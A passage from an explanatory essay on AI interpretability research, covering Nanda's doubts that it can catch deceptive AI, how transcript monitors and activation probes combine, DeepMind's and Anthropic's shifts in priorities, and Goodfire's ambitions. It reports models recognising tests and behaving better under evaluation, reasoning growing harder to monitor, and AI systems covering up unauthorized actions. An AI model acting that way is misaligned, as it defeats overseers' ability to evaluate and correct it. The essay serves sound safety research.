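Networks might also use concepts that no person has. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, perhaps soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). But he thinks new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break the solutions into manageable pieces.

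Been Kim of Google DeepMind tested whether people can learn a network's concepts. She had chess grandmasters study ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had explicitly understood some of the ideas. Newsroom America notes that it is hard to tell how complete this understanding was. The experiment supports a modest explanatory optimism, the view that experts can learn some of a network's concepts. Even so, a grandmaster who finds the same move as AlphaZero may be unable to explain how the program chose it.

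#### Whether it would catch deception

Nanda's doubts are more practical. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that interpretability would not provide highly reliable protection against a deceptive superintelligent system. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarised his view as the most ambitious vision of the field being "probably dead". In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy workings to give robust guarantees.

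One reply is that black-box methods can't give guarantees either, and Nanda accepts this. He recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several. If a monitor that reads transcripts misses 20% of deceptive plans, a probe misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, the two together would miss only 6%. If the probe misses every plan that the monitor misses, adding it catches no more plans. The value of white-box methods therefore depends on whether they catch cases that black-box methods miss, and one would hope they do when a model keeps its plans out of its written reasoning.

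#### Letting AI agents do the work

Some optimists expect AI agents to do most of the explaining. Cammarata wants researchers to study the network's neurons and circuits directly and run experiments "at agentic scale". Agents already write and test descriptions of neurons for Goodfire, and they could check far more connections than people can.

This is a strong reply to the objection that there is too much to study, but a weaker one to Hendrycks and Hiscott, since a million correct pages are just as hard for a person to grasp when an agent wrote them. People would also have to decide whether to trust the agents. They could check some claims by asking an agent to predict the result of an intervention and then running the intervention. But a claim that something is absent from the model would still depend on the agents having looked everywhere, which no short list of successful predictions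 can establish.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. Among its reasons, it cited disappointing progress towards that goal, both its own and other people's. Sparse autoencoders left too much error, and networks often compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to behave in ways worth studying for their own sake, such as recognising tests.

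In the team's main example, researchers at Anthropic learned something important about Claude Sonnet 4.5 while understanding very little of how it worked. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

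The 8% is uncertain because, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges in a footnote, subtracting the vector could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. This could have happened if the vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour. The team doesn't think it did, but considers it important to check.

To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers now choose a proxy task for each project, meaning a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. They start with the simplest methods, including black-box ones, and try something more elaborate only if those fail. One participant in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* already wanted research either to show increasing success at some task or to have a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful.

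#### Objections to the turn

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that major scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team acknowledges that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up.

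Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and said the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of an earlier list of open problems in AI safety because he was sceptical of it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take more resources than black-box methods, so if researchers compare the two on practical tasks, the interpretability work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as a method that fails, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may be invented.

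That danger is real, but a proxy task can also test understanding. Some of the same researchers had claimed that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did. A circuit that explains a behaviour should pass similar tests. The critic's worry applies more to tasks judged only by score, such as detecting harmful prompts, because a linear probe can get the best score without explaining anything.

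### Anthropic's new priorities and the 2027 goal

A year later, Anthropic changed course too. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction. The J-space work, published that July, described models at a level well above single features.

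Lindsey attributes the change partly to what developers now need. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers can learn less from transcripts, they have a more urgent need for monitors that read activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and the team has put a lot of work into answering that question.

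These reasons support doing useful work sooner, but they aren't evidence that full understanding is impossible. The team is still doing some basic research on how models think and generalise. However, the two best-known industrial teams in the field no longer treat complete reverse engineering as their main goal.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a public target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The target does not require explaining a whole model, because a problem can be detected from a good signal without knowing the mechanism behind it. The new priorities are therefore compatible with the target and may even bring it closer.

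The published results were still well short of the target in December 2026. Agents found a planted motive in only 12% to 15% of runs, which isn't reliable detection, although the conditions were deliberately hard. It is also difficult to say how many problems would count as "most", since nobody knows how many remain that no method has found.

### Those still aiming for full reverse engineering

Goodfire still aims to understand neural networks completely. Eric Ho, a co-founder who runs the company, predicted that researchers would "fully decode neural nets by 2028", according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and Ho was speaking on a venture capital firm's podcast, so he had reasons to sound confident.

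His colleague Cammarata is more careful. He says his retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands, and he thinks the outlook for language models may be far better than he had feared. But he told MIT Technology Review that readable neurons were not a full solution.

Google DeepMind's team supports continuing ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, but asks its proponents to show results on real tasks instead of reporting smaller errors. Goodfire could do this by using its neuron descriptions to predict a failure that nobody has yet seen in a large model. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction for a small model, using a circuit to predict that long lists would cause bracket mistakes.
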